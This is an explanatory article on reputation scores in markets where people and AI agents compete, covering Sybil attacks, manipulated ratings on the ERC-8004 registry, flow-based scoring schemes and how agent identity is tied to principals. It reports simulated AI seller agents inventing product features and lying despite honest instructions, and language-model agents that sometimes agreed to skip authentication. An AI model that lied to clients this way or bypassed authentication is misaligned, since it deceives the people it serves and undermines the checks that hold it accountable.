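The simulated platform couldn't check sellers' claims and had only complaints to go on, some of them mistaken. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that ignores complaint rates up to about 7.5%, so that honest sellers lose nothing to occasional unfair complaints. Above that level, the penalty is harsher for sellers with better scores, because buyers check trusted sellers' claims less and the same lie draws fewer complaints. In the simulation, a lie by a seller with a perfect score is about a fifth as likely to draw a complaint as one by a seller with the lowest score, so the penalty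 per complaint is 4.6 times as large. The researchers assumed this difference in complaints rather than measuring it. If it holds in real markets, it is another reason a high score can make cheating more attractive.

The penalty changed the sellers' conduct mainly when the researchers added a short note after any round in which a seller's score fell, prompting it to reconsider why it might have lost reputation and sales. Sellers then invented far fewer features. When they lost nothing by lying, they continued to lie. Explaining the reputation rule in the instructions did not produce the same self-correction.

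### Whose incentives matter

Whoever sets up an AI agent has some control over how strongly it responds to its score. An operator can include or leave out a note like the one Yang and colleagues added. Jung and colleagues got a similarly large change from a one-sentence reminder that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total. The reminder widened the gap between how often one reasoning model cooperated with generous opponents and with exploitative ones from 53 to 80 percentage points. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximize its own points, so their results describe models under that instruction.

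The agent may keep no memory of the job that caused a complaint, so the score has to work mainly by influencing the principal, who can choose a more honest model, test it, check its work and turn down jobs it does badly. A principal who would lose $12,000 in future fees has much more reason to pay for this than one who can start again for $500.

A principal who wants an honest agent may still end up with a dishonest one, though, as the sellers who lied despite honest instructions show. Freelancers can stop cheating once they decide to, but principals have to get their agent to comply and may not notice when it doesn't. A network that relies on scores to discipline agents should therefore send complaints and penalties to the principal promptly, with enough detail to trace the fault. It should also expect some agents to misbehave even when their principals have strong reasons to prevent it.

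## Can a shared score withstand raters who create many fake identities?

Complaints and praise can discipline an agent only if they come from real clients. An operator whose agent has a poor score could invent a few dozen clients and have each leave a top rating, without ever improving the work. This is called a Sybil attack, and theorists worked out its main limits two decades before AI agents began giving ratings.

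### Why fake identities are hard to keep out

A client who sees fifty good ratings assumes they came from about fifty different parties. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), showed how hard it is to verify this over a network. He distinguished an entity, the actual party, from an identity, the name or cryptographic key that the party presents. A central authority can vouch that each identity belongs to a different entity. Without one, a network has to test newcomers directly or let existing members vouch for them.

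A direct test works only if one entity cannot pass it on behalf of several identities. Suppose opening an account requires solving a puzzle that takes an ordinary laptop an hour. Someone with a thousand times the computing power can open a thousand accounts in that hour. Unless the network tests everyone at the same time, even someone with a single laptop can keep opening accounts by solving one puzzle after another. A network that mixes people and agents is close to the worst case for such tests, because a puzzle easy enough for a freelancer with an old laptop is trivial for a company that runs its agents in a data center.

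Vouching has similar problems. If the network admits anyone whom three members vouch for, three colluding members can admit as many fake identities as they like. Even a lone attacker can get fake identities admitted if honest members check identities at different times. With 900 honest members, the attacker can show a different identity to each group of three and get 300 admitted.

Douceur concluded that a network without an authority can keep out fake identities only if everyone has nearly equal resources and all the checks happen at once. If the network relies on vouching, it must also require more members to vouch for each identity than it has bad members. He thought these conditions were unrealistic for large systems. In most marketplaces, the company that runs the marketplace is the authority, and protection against fake identities is about as good as that company's identity checks.

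### Scores that fake identities can't move

A network that can't keep fake identities out might still give them no influence. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, worked out when this is possible. They treated a network as a graph, with a point for each identity and an arrow for each report of trust. A reputation function is a rule that turns this graph into scores. It is symmetric if the scores are "invariant under relabeling of nodes" (Traupman), meaning that they depend only on the pattern of reports, not on which identities are involved. A plain average of all ratings and a count of satisfied clients are both symmetric. A function is Sybil-proof if no member can gain by adding fake identities and inventing reports among them.

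Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric function, meaning one that depends only on the pattern of ratings, is Sybil-proof, except trivial ones such as giving everybody the same score. In their proof, an attacker copies the whole network. Suppose Ana has the best score among 500 members and Max has a poor one. Max creates 500 fake identities and has them rate one another exactly as the real members do. One of the fakes is now Ana's double, with the same ratings from doubles of her raters. A symmetric function must give the double the same score as Ana, and Max can do business under the double's name.

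Scores can escape this result if they start from someone the user already trusts. Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which such scores are Sybil-proof, and Stannat, Ileri and colleagues have since proposed a minimal set of requirements for resisting the most profitable attacks. One suitable score is the maximum flow. Each report is like a pipe, as wide as the trust it expresses, and the score is the amount of water that could flow from the user to the member being scored. If the only pipe from real members into Max's invented network has a width of 10, nobody in that network can score above 10, however many fakes there are and however wide the pipes between them.

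Members can still improve their rank without raising their own score. Suppose a client gives Ana 10 points of trust and Ben 1, and Ana's endorsement gives Ben another 10. Ben scores 11 and Ana scores 10. If Ana moves her endorsement to a fake identity that nobody else trusts, Ben drops to 1 and Ana ranks above him.

Under this method, a freelancer might score 12 for one client, 3 for another and nothing for a third who has no links to anyone the freelancer has worked for. People and agents can share the method of calculation, but there is no single score to print beside a name. The network could produce one by choosing the same trusted starting points for everybody, but it would then be acting as the central authority that the method was supposed to replace.

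### What happened in an open registry

ERC-8004 is a useful test because it launched without an authority or a trusted starting point. Anyone can register an AI agent on a public blockchain, and any account can rate it except those belonging to the agent's owner and authorized operators. An early draft of the specification from Ethereum described raters as "human or agent" and required the agent being rated to authorize each of them in advance, but warned that Sybil attacks would still be possible. The deployed registry doesn't require this authorization.

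Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) from the launch in early 2026 to May 13. That gave them 173,473 agents and about 155,000 ratings. They set four conditions for a trustworthy score:

- All the ratings in it measure the same thing on the same scale.
- A minority of hostile raters can't move it as they please.
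- Each rating reflects a real dealing.
- Manipulating the score costs more than the manipulator can gain.

The registry met none of them. It mixes units so freely that many averages are meaningless, and it accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings came with no evidence of a payment or a task. During the study, only 6.2% of reviewers on Base made any payment of the kind used by x402, a system that lets software pay for an online service as it requests it.

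The registry's designers never offered the raw average as a measure of trust. They expected outside services to assess the raters and filter out the bad ones, but Xiong and colleagues found that those services had not yet emerged.

| Blockchain | Ratings | Reviewers | Share of reviewers flagged | Rated agents with no valid feedback after removing flagged ratings | Median cost of one rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
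| Ethereum | 3,058 | 618 | 73.5% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 29,444 | 76 | 59.2% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 122,798 | 3,073 | 90.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers by tracing how their accounts were funded. A new blockchain account needs a little currency to pay transaction fees, and somebody has to send it. The researchers identified the first funder of each reviewer's account, traced that funder's own funding back to its source, and treated reviewers with a common source as one possible campaign.

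"Candidates" is the right word for these groups. A company may fund accounts for its genuine customers. Strangers who withdraw money from the same exchange could also share a first funder, because the method excludes smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) but not necessarily an exchange's ordinary accounts. An attacker who funds every account from a different source avoids detection. Nobody has an independent list of fake accounts to check the method against, so the 90.6% on Base is best read as the share of reviewers whose independence is in doubt.

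Some groups of reviewers behave in ways that make innocent explanations less likely. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with one funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts never made another transaction. This activity looks automated, but it isn't always self-promotion. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, flagged ratings raised the median Ethereum agent's score by 11 points and lowered the median BNB Smart Chain agent's by 9.1.

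### The price of a better average

The registry could easily stop ratings of −155,000 by limiting them to a range of 0 to 100. That would not stop an attacker from adding many top ratings. If an agent has *n* ratings that average *m*, the number of top ratings needed to lift the average to a threshold τ is

*k* = *n*(τ − *m*) / (*v*max − τ),

rounded up, where *v*max is the highest rating allowed. An agent with 20 ratings averaging 85 needs 20 × 5 / 10, or ten ratings of 100, to reach 90. At the median cost per rating, the ten would cost 55 cents on Ethereum and less than 3 cents on Base.

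The price of the attack rises only in proportion to the number of existing ratings. To raise an average of 85 across 1,000 ratings to 90, the operator would need 500 fake ratings, which cost $1.35 on Base. Few agents have close to 1,000 ratings. Xiong and colleagues calculated that on each blockchain the median agent could reach 90 with one extra top rating. Using the median instead of the mean would protect against a few extreme values, but an attacker who can supply more than half of the ratings also controls the median.

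These sums are tiny, but agents have also earned little so far. Among the agents on Base to which the researchers could trace payments, the median had received $0.70, which is still 259 times the cost of a rating.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry tie each rating to a payment or task it can verify. Raters can currently attach proof of payment, but nobody checks it. The researchers flagged 92.6% of the Base ratings that included such proof, the same share as for ratings with no evidence.

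### What a paid job proves

Even a real purchase doesn't guarantee an honest review. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studied Amazon sellers who recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups. The reviewer buys the product, posts a five-star review and gets a refund from the seller, so to Amazon they look like an ordinary customer. The paper found that the practice raised ratings for a short time and had a large effect on sales. After sellers stopped buying reviews, their average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that the products were mostly poor.

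People will also sell false ratings, so a rule that only humans may rate would not have stopped this market. But human reviewers are expensive. If a product costs $10 to make and Amazon's commission is $4, each fake review costs the seller $14, plus any extra payment to the reviewer. Ten reviews cost at least $140, and the seller has to find ten willing strangers, any of whom could report the scheme.

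An operator who runs both the selling agent and its clients avoids most of that expense. The work need not be real, and the operator gets back everything the fake clients pay except the marketplace's commission. If the commission is 10%, ten fake ratings from $1 jobs cost $1, and ten from $100 jobs cost $100. A paid-job rule therefore works better if the network also gives more weight to ratings from larger jobs. It should weight each rating by the job's commission, since that is the only money the attacker loses.

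### Scoring by payments: Anduin

Payments to established businesses are harder to fake than payments between one's own accounts. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to build a score with a trusted starting point. All four authors did the work at Circle Research, part of the company that issues USDC, the digital dollar in which most x402 payments settle. Circle therefore has a commercial interest in finding uses for payment records, though the method can still be judged on its merits.

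Suppose a client's agent needs a new translation service. Anduin starts from the services the client already pays, then finds other buyers who pay them and the translation services those buyers pay. Each payment link has a capacity equal to the dollars paid over it, and a service's score is the amount that can flow to it from the client.

The researchers compare three versions of the score in one example. A client has paid a familiar service $4. One other buyer has paid $8 to that service and $8 to a candidate, and another has paid $1 to each. The maximum flow is 4, because everything has to pass through the client's $4 link. Limits like this leave many candidates tied, so the researchers also tried looser versions. If each of the other buyers gets a separate $4 allowance, the score is 4 + 1, or 5. In the amplified version, the buyers pool their two $4 allowances and the larger buyer can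 use the full $8, so the score is 8.

A fraudster can invent a thousand buyers and have them all pay a fake translation service, losing only the transaction fees. But each buyer counts only once it has also paid a service that the client really uses. Ramji and colleagues proved that in all three versions the fake service's score cannot exceed the total that the attacker pays to services the client really uses. The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of those services and that no honest buyer has paid the fake one. It does not cover a fraudster who does good work for a while and then cheats.

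To test the scores, the researchers collected records of 66.1 million x402 payments worth $6.1 million. They ranked providers using 90 days of payments, then looked at 813 buyers who, in the following 30 days, tried an established provider that was new to them. A good ranking should have put that provider first. The researchers then calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to get a fake provider to the top, or into the top 25, for all 813 buyers.

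| Ranking method | Next provider ranked first | Cost to reach first place | Cost to reach the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of buyers who share a provider with the client | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, separate allowances | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Anduin, amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The amplified score predicted buyers' choices about as well as counting shared buyers did, and cost 23 times as much to manipulate. That cost, $8,259, is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in total. Individual buyers are less well protected. An attacker would need only $291 to reach first place for the biggest spender alone, who had paid $12,612. The attacker also receives what it buys from the familiar services, so the net cost could be lower. The test measured whether a ranking predicts whom buyers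 pay next, not whether the work is good.

Honest newcomers lose visibility. A new provider has no score until a buyer with a suitable connection tries it, and a new client gets no rankings at all. The test left out providers with fewer than two buyers, so it doesn't measure how long a new provider would wait for a score.

If people joined such a market, their scores would depend heavily on whether capacity was measured in dollars or by the number of payments. A $100 freelance job would count as much as 10,000 purchases at the x402 median of one cent under the dollar measure, but only as much as one purchase under the payment count. The dollar advantage would hold until the client's own small payments limited the flow. Counting payments ranked candidates slightly better overall in the test, but it is easier to fake because an attacker can add payments for little more than the transaction fee.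 The dollar measure would tend to favor people who do a few large jobs, while the payment count would favor agents that do many small ones.

### Trust as a spending limit: AgentValve

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), from Purdue University, Google and Mysten Labs, uses flow to limit how much money clients can lose. Each link's capacity is the amount of money one member trusts another with, and a payment goes through only if a chain of links, or several chains together, has enough spare capacity to cover it. AgentValve reserves that capacity until the client reports on the work. A good report frees it and adds a direct link from client to seller worth as much as the payment. A bad report permanently removes the reserved capacity. If the client doesn't report by a deadline, AgentValve frees the capacity but adds no link.

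Suppose honest members have only two links into a group of fraudsters, each with a capacity of $10. The honest members can't have more than $20 at risk with the whole group at any one time, whether it has four identities or 10,000. In tests on a network derived from real Ethereum transactions, the researchers attached up to 10,000 fake identities to groups of accounts. The amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of fakes under a simple count of positive reports, but stayed within the limit under AgentValve. The proof guarantees this result, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as intended.

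The network's designers have to pick founding members they assume are honest. A new seller pays a non-refundable fee and gets a link from one of these founders, with a capacity equal to the fee. A fraudster therefore has to pay $100 to be able to steal $100, and splitting the fee among many identities gains nothing.

An honest newcomer must pay the same fee. A freelancer who wants to start with a $100 job has to give up $100 first, which is the whole payment. Starting small is cheaper. After paying a $10 fee, the freelancer could do a $10 job for a newly registered client and earn a $10 direct link. Further jobs of $10, $20, $40 and $80 for the same client would each double the link, so a $100 job becomes possible after five good jobs worth $160 in total. The fee and the slow start are another form of newcomer dues. But a patient fraudster can build up a link in the same way, and the limit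 covers only the money at risk at one moment, so losses can add up over time. If clients don't notice a fraud before the deadline, the capacity comes back and the fraudster can use it again.

AgentValve also refuses many honest payments when members have few links. In the Ethereum-derived network, with 1,055 accounts and 1,628 links, only half of 100 attempted payments went through under the loosest limits tested, which allowed up to eight chains of up to ten links. In 44 cases, no route had enough capacity. Under the same limits, all the payments succeeded in an artificial network of 8,192 members with six outgoing links each. A freelancer with three regular clients is closer to the members of the Ethereum-derived network, and could lose work to an agent that has built up hundreds of links.

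### When agents rate people

The ERC-8004 registry holds ratings of AI agents, so its figures don't show what happens to people's scores. The arithmetic is the same for a freelancer, though, and pushing a good score down takes fewer ratings than pulling a mediocre one up. To drag an average from *m* down to τ with ratings of zero, an attacker needs

*k* = *n*(*m* − τ) / τ,

rounded up. If the threshold is 90 out of 100, each zero cancels nine perfect ratings.

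The freelancer from the first example, with 48 good jobs out of 50, and the agent, with 960 out of 1,000, both score 96%. Four fake failures would put the freelancer below 90%, but it would take 67 to do the same to the agent. The freelancer would then need six good jobs in a row to get back to 90%, which takes three weeks at two jobs a week. The agent would need three, which take less than two hours at fifty a day. A shared threshold therefore exposes people more than agents to false complaints, because people work more slowly and have shorter records.

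A paid-job rule protects the freelancer from sabotage far better than it protects clients from self-promotion. An operator who invents clients for its own agent gets most of the money back. A rival who wants to leave the freelancer four bad ratings has to hire the freelancer four times at $100 each, and the freelancer keeps the money. This protection works only if the client can't get a refund by complaining, so a network needs to settle disputes before it counts the rating. AI agents make this kind of sabotage more practical, since one operator can run four plausible clients that post jobs, discuss the work and find fault with it.

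Flow-based methods differ in how well they resist sabotage. Anduin has no negative ratings, so an attacker can only push a freelancer down the list by promoting others, but genuine complaints don't count either. In AgentValve, a malicious client's bad reports destroy trust along the whole chain. Zhang, Luo and Kate proved a limit on this damage. With chains of up to ten links, each dollar that attackers pay to honest members can destroy at most $9 of capacity between honest members. In the Ethereum-derived network, the average damage was at most $3.60 per dollar.

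False ratings of agents can hurt people too. If a marketplace ranks all bidders together by score, ten agents with bought scores of 100 can push a freelancer who earned a 96 off the first page. If it also gives more weight to raters with good scores, agents that inflate one another's scores gain extra influence over the scores of everyone they rate, including people.

Listing people and agents separately would keep the fake agents off the freelancers' page, but it would not stop the four false clients as long as agents may rate people. To deal with them, the network has to limit how much any one principal (the person or company behind an account) can affect a score, however many accounts the principal runs. The same limit can apply to a person with one account and a company with a thousand agents. To enforce it, the network has to know which accounts belong to the same principal. Checking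 that each rater is a real person would not establish this for agents that legitimately hire people.

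## What should an AI agent's reputation be attached to?

A freelancer's rating describes one person. The same person who did last year's jobs will do the next one, remembers the complaints, and can be sued over them. An AI agent's rating could describe the underlying model, a particular configuration of the agent, one running copy, the account that stores the ratings, or the person or organization responsible for all of these.

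*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) traces the difference between people and AI agents to the human body, which persists through sleep and changes of role. Passports, fingerprint checks and employment records rely on this continuity. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are also stable, but many copies of the model can run at once, and an operator can change an agent's instructions, tools and credentials at any time.

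| Bearer of the record | If the operator updates the model | If the operator copies the agent | If the operator sells the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The new model starts with no record | All copies share the record | The record stays with the model, whoever runs it |
| Configured agent (model, instructions, tools, memory) | The network must decide whether it is still the same agent | Copies share the record until they diverge | The record follows the configuration, if the buyer gets that too |
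| Running copy | The record ends with the old process | The new copy starts with no record | The record lasts only as long as the process |
| Account or key | The record continues, even if the work gets worse | Copies share it only if they use the same account | The buyer gets the record |
| Principal | The record continues | All copies share the record | The seller keeps the record |

An AI agent needs two linked reputation records, one for its current configuration and one for its principal. To help clients choose well, a record has to follow whatever determines the quality of the next job, which is mostly the configured agent. To deter cheating, it has to follow whoever would lose money, which is the principal. A freelancer both does the work and bears the loss, so one record is enough for a freelancer.

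### When the model changes

Many developers want an agent to survive a change of model. In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) define a lasting agent by its identity file, its memory, and its own code and instructions, and treat the model as replaceable. They moved a working agent from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude with its memory and task history intact, so by their definition it was still the same agent. This continuity is useful to the agent's owner, but a client needs to know whether the agent behaves the same way after the move, and Zhao and Zhao don't claim that it did.

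*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes a design that favors the client. When an agent's model changes, the earlier evidence expires and the agent has to prove itself again. Discarding all of it seems wasteful after a small update, so a network could instead give old ratings less weight. If the agent with 1,000 past jobs keeps 10% of its evidence, Prost's measure of uncertainty rises from 0.002 to about 0.020, compared with 1 if it keeps none.

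Either rule gives operators a reason to misreport. Operators with good records will want to hide updates, while those with bad records will want to announce updates that change nothing, which is another form of whitewashing. Failures should therefore stay on the principal's record even when the agent's record is reset.

Detecting a hidden update is harder. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering a hash of the model and comparing the agent's behavior with its registered profile. The hash is a short code that changes if the model's files change, so it is little help when an operator rents a model over the internet and never sees its files. Behavioral checks still work in that case, but they need enough new jobs to reveal a difference, and clients bear the risk until then.

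### How much one copy's record says about another

If two copies use the same model, instructions and tools for the same kind of work, a rating of one is good evidence about the other. The evidence is weaker if any of these differ. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's abilities depend on its tools as well as its model. A copy that can make bank transfers may fail in ways that a copy limited to spreadsheets can't. Copies that keep memories also become less alike as they serve different clients.

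Even between identical copies, a long shared record can be less informative than it looks, because their failures tend to come together. Suppose there are *n* outcomes, and *r* is the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their average is then 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times what it would be if they were independent. The record is therefore worth only as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent outcomes. For 1,000 ratings and an *r* of 0.1, that is about 10. Further ratings barely help, since the result can never exceed 1/*r*.

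Here *r* covers failures that share a temporary cause, such as a spreadsheet tool that broke for a week. It doesn't include the copies' equal skill, because the ratings are supposed to measure that skill.

This reverses the comparison between the two bidders at the start. If the agent's 1,000 jobs are worth only ten independent ones, its uncertainty is about 0.17, more than four times the freelancer's 0.038. The freelancer's results can also be correlated, because people have bad weeks. With the same correlation as the agent's, the freelancer's 50 jobs would be worth about 8.5, and the two records would be almost equally informative.

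The 0.1 is an assumption, and the result also depends heavily on how long a shared fault lasts. At fifty jobs a day, the agent needs 20 days to do 1,000. If each fault lasts one day and different days are independent, each day gives as much information as about 8.5 independent jobs, and the whole record as much as about 169. A network could estimate *r* from the day-to-day variation in its own complaints. With a 4% failure rate and independent failures, the agent would average two bad jobs a day with a standard deviation of 1.4. If *r* were 0.1 within each day, the standard deviation would be 3.4, with more days without failures and a few days with many.

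An average failure rate also doesn't show the risk that every copy of an agent fails at once. A client who gives 100 jobs a day to 100 unrelated freelancers, each with a 4% failure rate, should expect about four failures a day and will rarely see more than ten. If the client instead uses 100 copies of one agent, with a shared flaw that makes them all fail on one day in 25, the average is still four failures a day, but all 100 jobs fail on the same day.

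Hiring agents from several companies may not remove this risk, since the agents may all run on the same model. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that in open networks no company deploying agents can tell how much the others rely on the same models. A profile should therefore name the model even if the score is attached to the configured agent.

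### When an operator sells a good name

Reputations can also be transferred. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes ERC-7857, a standard that represents an agent as a blockchain token, and these tokens can be sold openly. An operator can also sell a password or a private key, which leaves no public trace.

*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is their name. If customers can't see when a name changes owners, a market for names always exists, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy the good names. Friedman and Resnick note that a reputation is then weaker evidence of skill, though still some evidence.

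Tadelis's model is about ability, but dishonest buyers want good names too. A fraudster who bought the account of the purchasing agent with $10,000 of weekly business could steal $7,000 from its clients once and disappear, so they would pay up to $7,000 for the account. An honest buyer would pay up to the value of the future fees, which came to $6,000 for a less patient operator and $12,000 for a more patient one. The fraudster would therefore outbid the less patient honest buyer but not the more patient one.

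One advantage of letting operators sell their names is that an operator who is about to retire has a reason to protect the record. If an honest buyer will pay $12,000 for the name, the operator does better to sell it than to steal $7,000. *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* shows that owners in such a market keep working hard until the end of their careers, but that the market can collapse if customers learn of each sale. Filipovich (2000) found that in economies with a finite number of generations and imperfectly informed buyers, trade in names did not improve outcomes and could make them worse.

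When a freelancer sells an account, the buyer gets the ratings without the skill that earned them. The seller of an agent can also hand over its instructions and memory, so the quality of the work may survive the sale, but the buyer may be less honest than the seller. This is a good reason to let the agent's record transfer while showing the buyer's own record beside it. This would weaken the market for agents' records, which gives retiring operators a reason to stay honest, but an operator who plans to run other agents would still have their own record to protect.

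### Whether a shared record disciplines its members

If the score were attached to the model, every operator who runs that model would share one record. Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, examined when a shared reputation makes members of a group behave well. A group's reputation reflects the average conduct of its members, and members have no incentive to protect it if nobody can observe what each of them does. If 1,000 operators do equal amounts of work, one who fails every client keeps all the money but lowers the group's success rate by only a tenth of a percentage point.

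A group's record can discipline its members only if someone identifies the culprits and excludes them. Customers can sometimes do this, but otherwise the group has to. Car buyers, for example, don't know which worker fitted the brakes, but the manufacturer's reputation gives it a reason to find careless workers and fire them.

In Tirole's model, a firm can end up with either a good or a bad reputation, even with the same workers. Careful work takes effort, but careless workers risk losing their jobs. Suppose carelessness saves a worker effort worth $300 over time, while the higher risk of dismissal costs the equivalent of four weeks' pay. A firm with a good reputation can charge more and pay $100 a week. Carelessness would cost its workers $400, so they work carefully and the firm keeps its good reputation. A firm with a bad reputation can pay only $60 a week. Carelessness costs its workers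 $240, which is less than the effort saved, so they are careless and the firm's reputation stays bad.

A bad group reputation can also outlast the people who caused it. Tirole shows this in a related model of corruption, in which people know only part of their trading partners' histories. After one period of widespread cheating, newcomers may face suspicion for so long that they too do better by cheating, and the group stays corrupt permanently. A crackdown lasting one period may not change this. Tirole finds that a firm in that position may be able to recover only by firing everyone, including the honest workers.

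A principal with 100 copies of an agent has an easier job than the car manufacturer, because all the harm from a bad record falls on it and it can replace every copy in an afternoon. But clients have no reason to trust the replacements unless someone verifies that they are different. The principal also needs to know which agent failed, which is harder when agents share keys, as they did at 45.6% of organizations in a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite.

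A model-level record does not give operators the same incentive. It might push the model's developer to cut off operators that misuse the model, but only if complaints reach the developer and name the operator. The model's record works better as background information about an agent that has no ratings yet.

### Tying an agent to its principal

Linking an agent to a principal takes a chain of signed statements. An issuer checks who the principal is and signs a credential for them. The principal then signs a credential for the agent, which contains the agent's public key, its permissions and when they expire. The agent signs each job or rating with the matching private key. The network checks the whole chain, then files the result under both the agent and the principal.

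*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says that a useful identity record names the particular agent instance, its operator, and the person or process that authorized it. The record also lists the agent's tools, permissions and expiry date, and includes enough evidence to reconstruct what the agent did.

*Provable Authority* (2026) describes two existing payment protocols that cover parts of this. In Google's, the user signs a mandate tied to the exact contents of a transaction. Visa's lets merchants authenticate agents. The paper proposes checking an agent's authority against the same company record that covers human delegates, so that a purchase would be traceable to the company whether an employee or an agent made it.

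The OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes several ways to give agents an identity, some better suited to reputation than others. An identity derived from a user's login session can be traced directly to that user, but it must be tied to a more permanent identifier for ratings to accumulate over the years. If each agent had a portable identifier, it could be rated across many markets, but the ratings would deter nobody unless the identifier could also be traced to a principal.

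Agent credential systems still lack some basic parts. If a client's agent hires a second agent, which hires a third, no agent should pass on more authority than it received, but Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying such a chain. Reid and colleagues also found no widely trusted issuer of agent credentials. They compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service, filled for secure websites. Credentials are also difficult to withdraw without a central provider. Current systems instead rely on credentials that expire quickly, which work poorly for long-running agents.

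The network's own software, not the agents, has to refuse any rating or job that arrives without a valid chain. *Toward Web 4.0* describes an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which language-model agents occasionally agreed to skip authentication altogether.

### Merging ratings from one principal

Once the links exist, the network can merge ratings that come from the same source. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. That is about 88 agents for each known principal. Reid and colleagues recommend disregarding large numbers of endorsements that all trace back to one principal.

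Suppose an agent has 80 ratings of 100 from agents belonging to a single client, and 20 ratings averaging 85 from 20 unrelated clients. The plain average is 97, but it falls to 85.7 if each client counts once. Ratings from the agent's own principal should not count.

Counting each principal once is harsh on a large company that has honestly used an agent 80 times. One compromise is to use the formula for correlated outcomes. If ratings from one principal have a correlation of 0.5, the 80 ratings count as about two, and that principal's ratings could never count as more than two, however many it left. The average would then be 86.4. The same rule can cover a freelancer's regular client, who may also leave dozens of ratings.

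### One identifier per person

Tying an agent's reputation to its principal works only if the principal can't return under a new identity. Friedman and Resnick proposed "once-in-a-lifetime identifiers" to prevent this without making people reveal their names. A trusted intermediary gives each person at most one identifier for each arena, such as a single marketplace or a group of related forums. People can still use disposable names, but other members won't cooperate with anyone who does. Choosing the permanent identifier signals a commitment to keep one's record. In their model, everyone chooses it, newcomers no longer have to accept worse treatment at first, and everyone cooperates except by mistake.

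Friedman and Resnick also explain how to stop the intermediary from learning which identifier belongs to whom. In a paper version of the method, Ana types a new identifier on a sheet and seals it in an envelope with carbon paper. She signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that she hasn't asked for a certified identifier before, then signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the sheet. Ana opens the envelope and takes out a certified identifier that the intermediary has never seen.

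The digital version is called a blind signature. In the common RSA system, Ana multiplies her identifier *m* by *s*ᵉ, where *s* is a secret random number and *e* is part of the intermediary's public key. The intermediary raises the result to its private power *d*, which gives *m*ᵈ × *s*. Ana divides by *s* and keeps *m*ᵈ, which is a valid signature on *m*. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large public number. The intermediary could still guess who she is if she used the identifier immediately, so Friedman and Resnick advise waiting a random length of time.

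Personhood credentials are a modern version of this idea. They show that the holder is a real person who hasn't received one from the same issuer before, without revealing who they are. "Proof of personhood" is the broader term for methods of limiting people to one account each. World, a company that Sam Altman co-founded, uses iris scans for this purpose and began enrolling people in the United States in 2025. EU law requires digital identity wallets, but Otsuka and colleagues note that these are designed for citizens, not agents. Reid and colleagues reported in August 2026 that no deployed reputation system met their requirements for agent networks, which include identity infrastructure that can resist Sybil attacks.

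A rule of one account per person doesn't directly apply to agents, because a person may have good reasons to run fifty of them. *Toward Web 4.0* suggests that an agent's uniqueness would have to depend on its model, operator and declared capabilities. For reputation, it is simpler to give the principal one permanent identifier and let any number of agents operate under it. Freelancers could use the same kind of identifier for themselves.

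### Privacy, rented names and shell companies

Friedman and Resnick wanted to protect anonymity because some communities, such as support groups for people with AIDS, can't function without it. They also describe an online group of about 400 parents of premature babies that discovered an impostor, a girl who said she was 15. Many parents stopped posting, and members began giving a coordinator information to prove who they were. If each person had one permanent identifier across all such groups, other groups could have excluded the impostor without anyone learning the parents' names.

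An identifier used across more markets, however, reveals more about the person behind it. If every agent that a person runs shares one public identifier, an observer can connect that person's purchases, freelance work and political donations. Using a separate identifier in each market avoids this, but it also lets someone who cheats in one market start with a clean record in another.

People can also rent out their identities. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to do this, but the Amazon reviewers who traded five-star reviews for refunds suggest that small payments can overcome that reluctance. If someone who never plans to use a marketplace will lend their credential for $200, a fraudster who expects to steal $7,000 will pay it. The supply is limited because a person can lend only one credential per arena. Making the lender liable for the agent's conduct should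 raise the price, though not by much if the lender has no money.

A lasting reputation is harder to attach to a company because one person can own many companies. An operator could register a new company for each fleet of agents and abandon it after a fraud, as the "chameleon" trucking firms do. A network can require every company to name the person who controls it, and combine the records of companies with the same controller. Dishonest operators may then pay someone else to pose as the controller, so large accounts may still need a stake.

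Permanent identifiers can shut out people who lack the necessary documents. They also leave no escape from a false or outdated complaint, unless the network gives complaints less weight as they age. It can apply this rule to freelancers and principals alike without letting anyone choose when to erase a complaint.

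## Do ratings of people and of AI agents inflate at the same rate?

Clients on several marketplaces have mostly stopped leaving bad ratings, apparently because they don't want to hurt the person they are rating. When this happens, linking ratings to the right principal is of little use. If clients feel less sympathy for software, an AI agent could end up with a lower score than a freelancer who does the same work.

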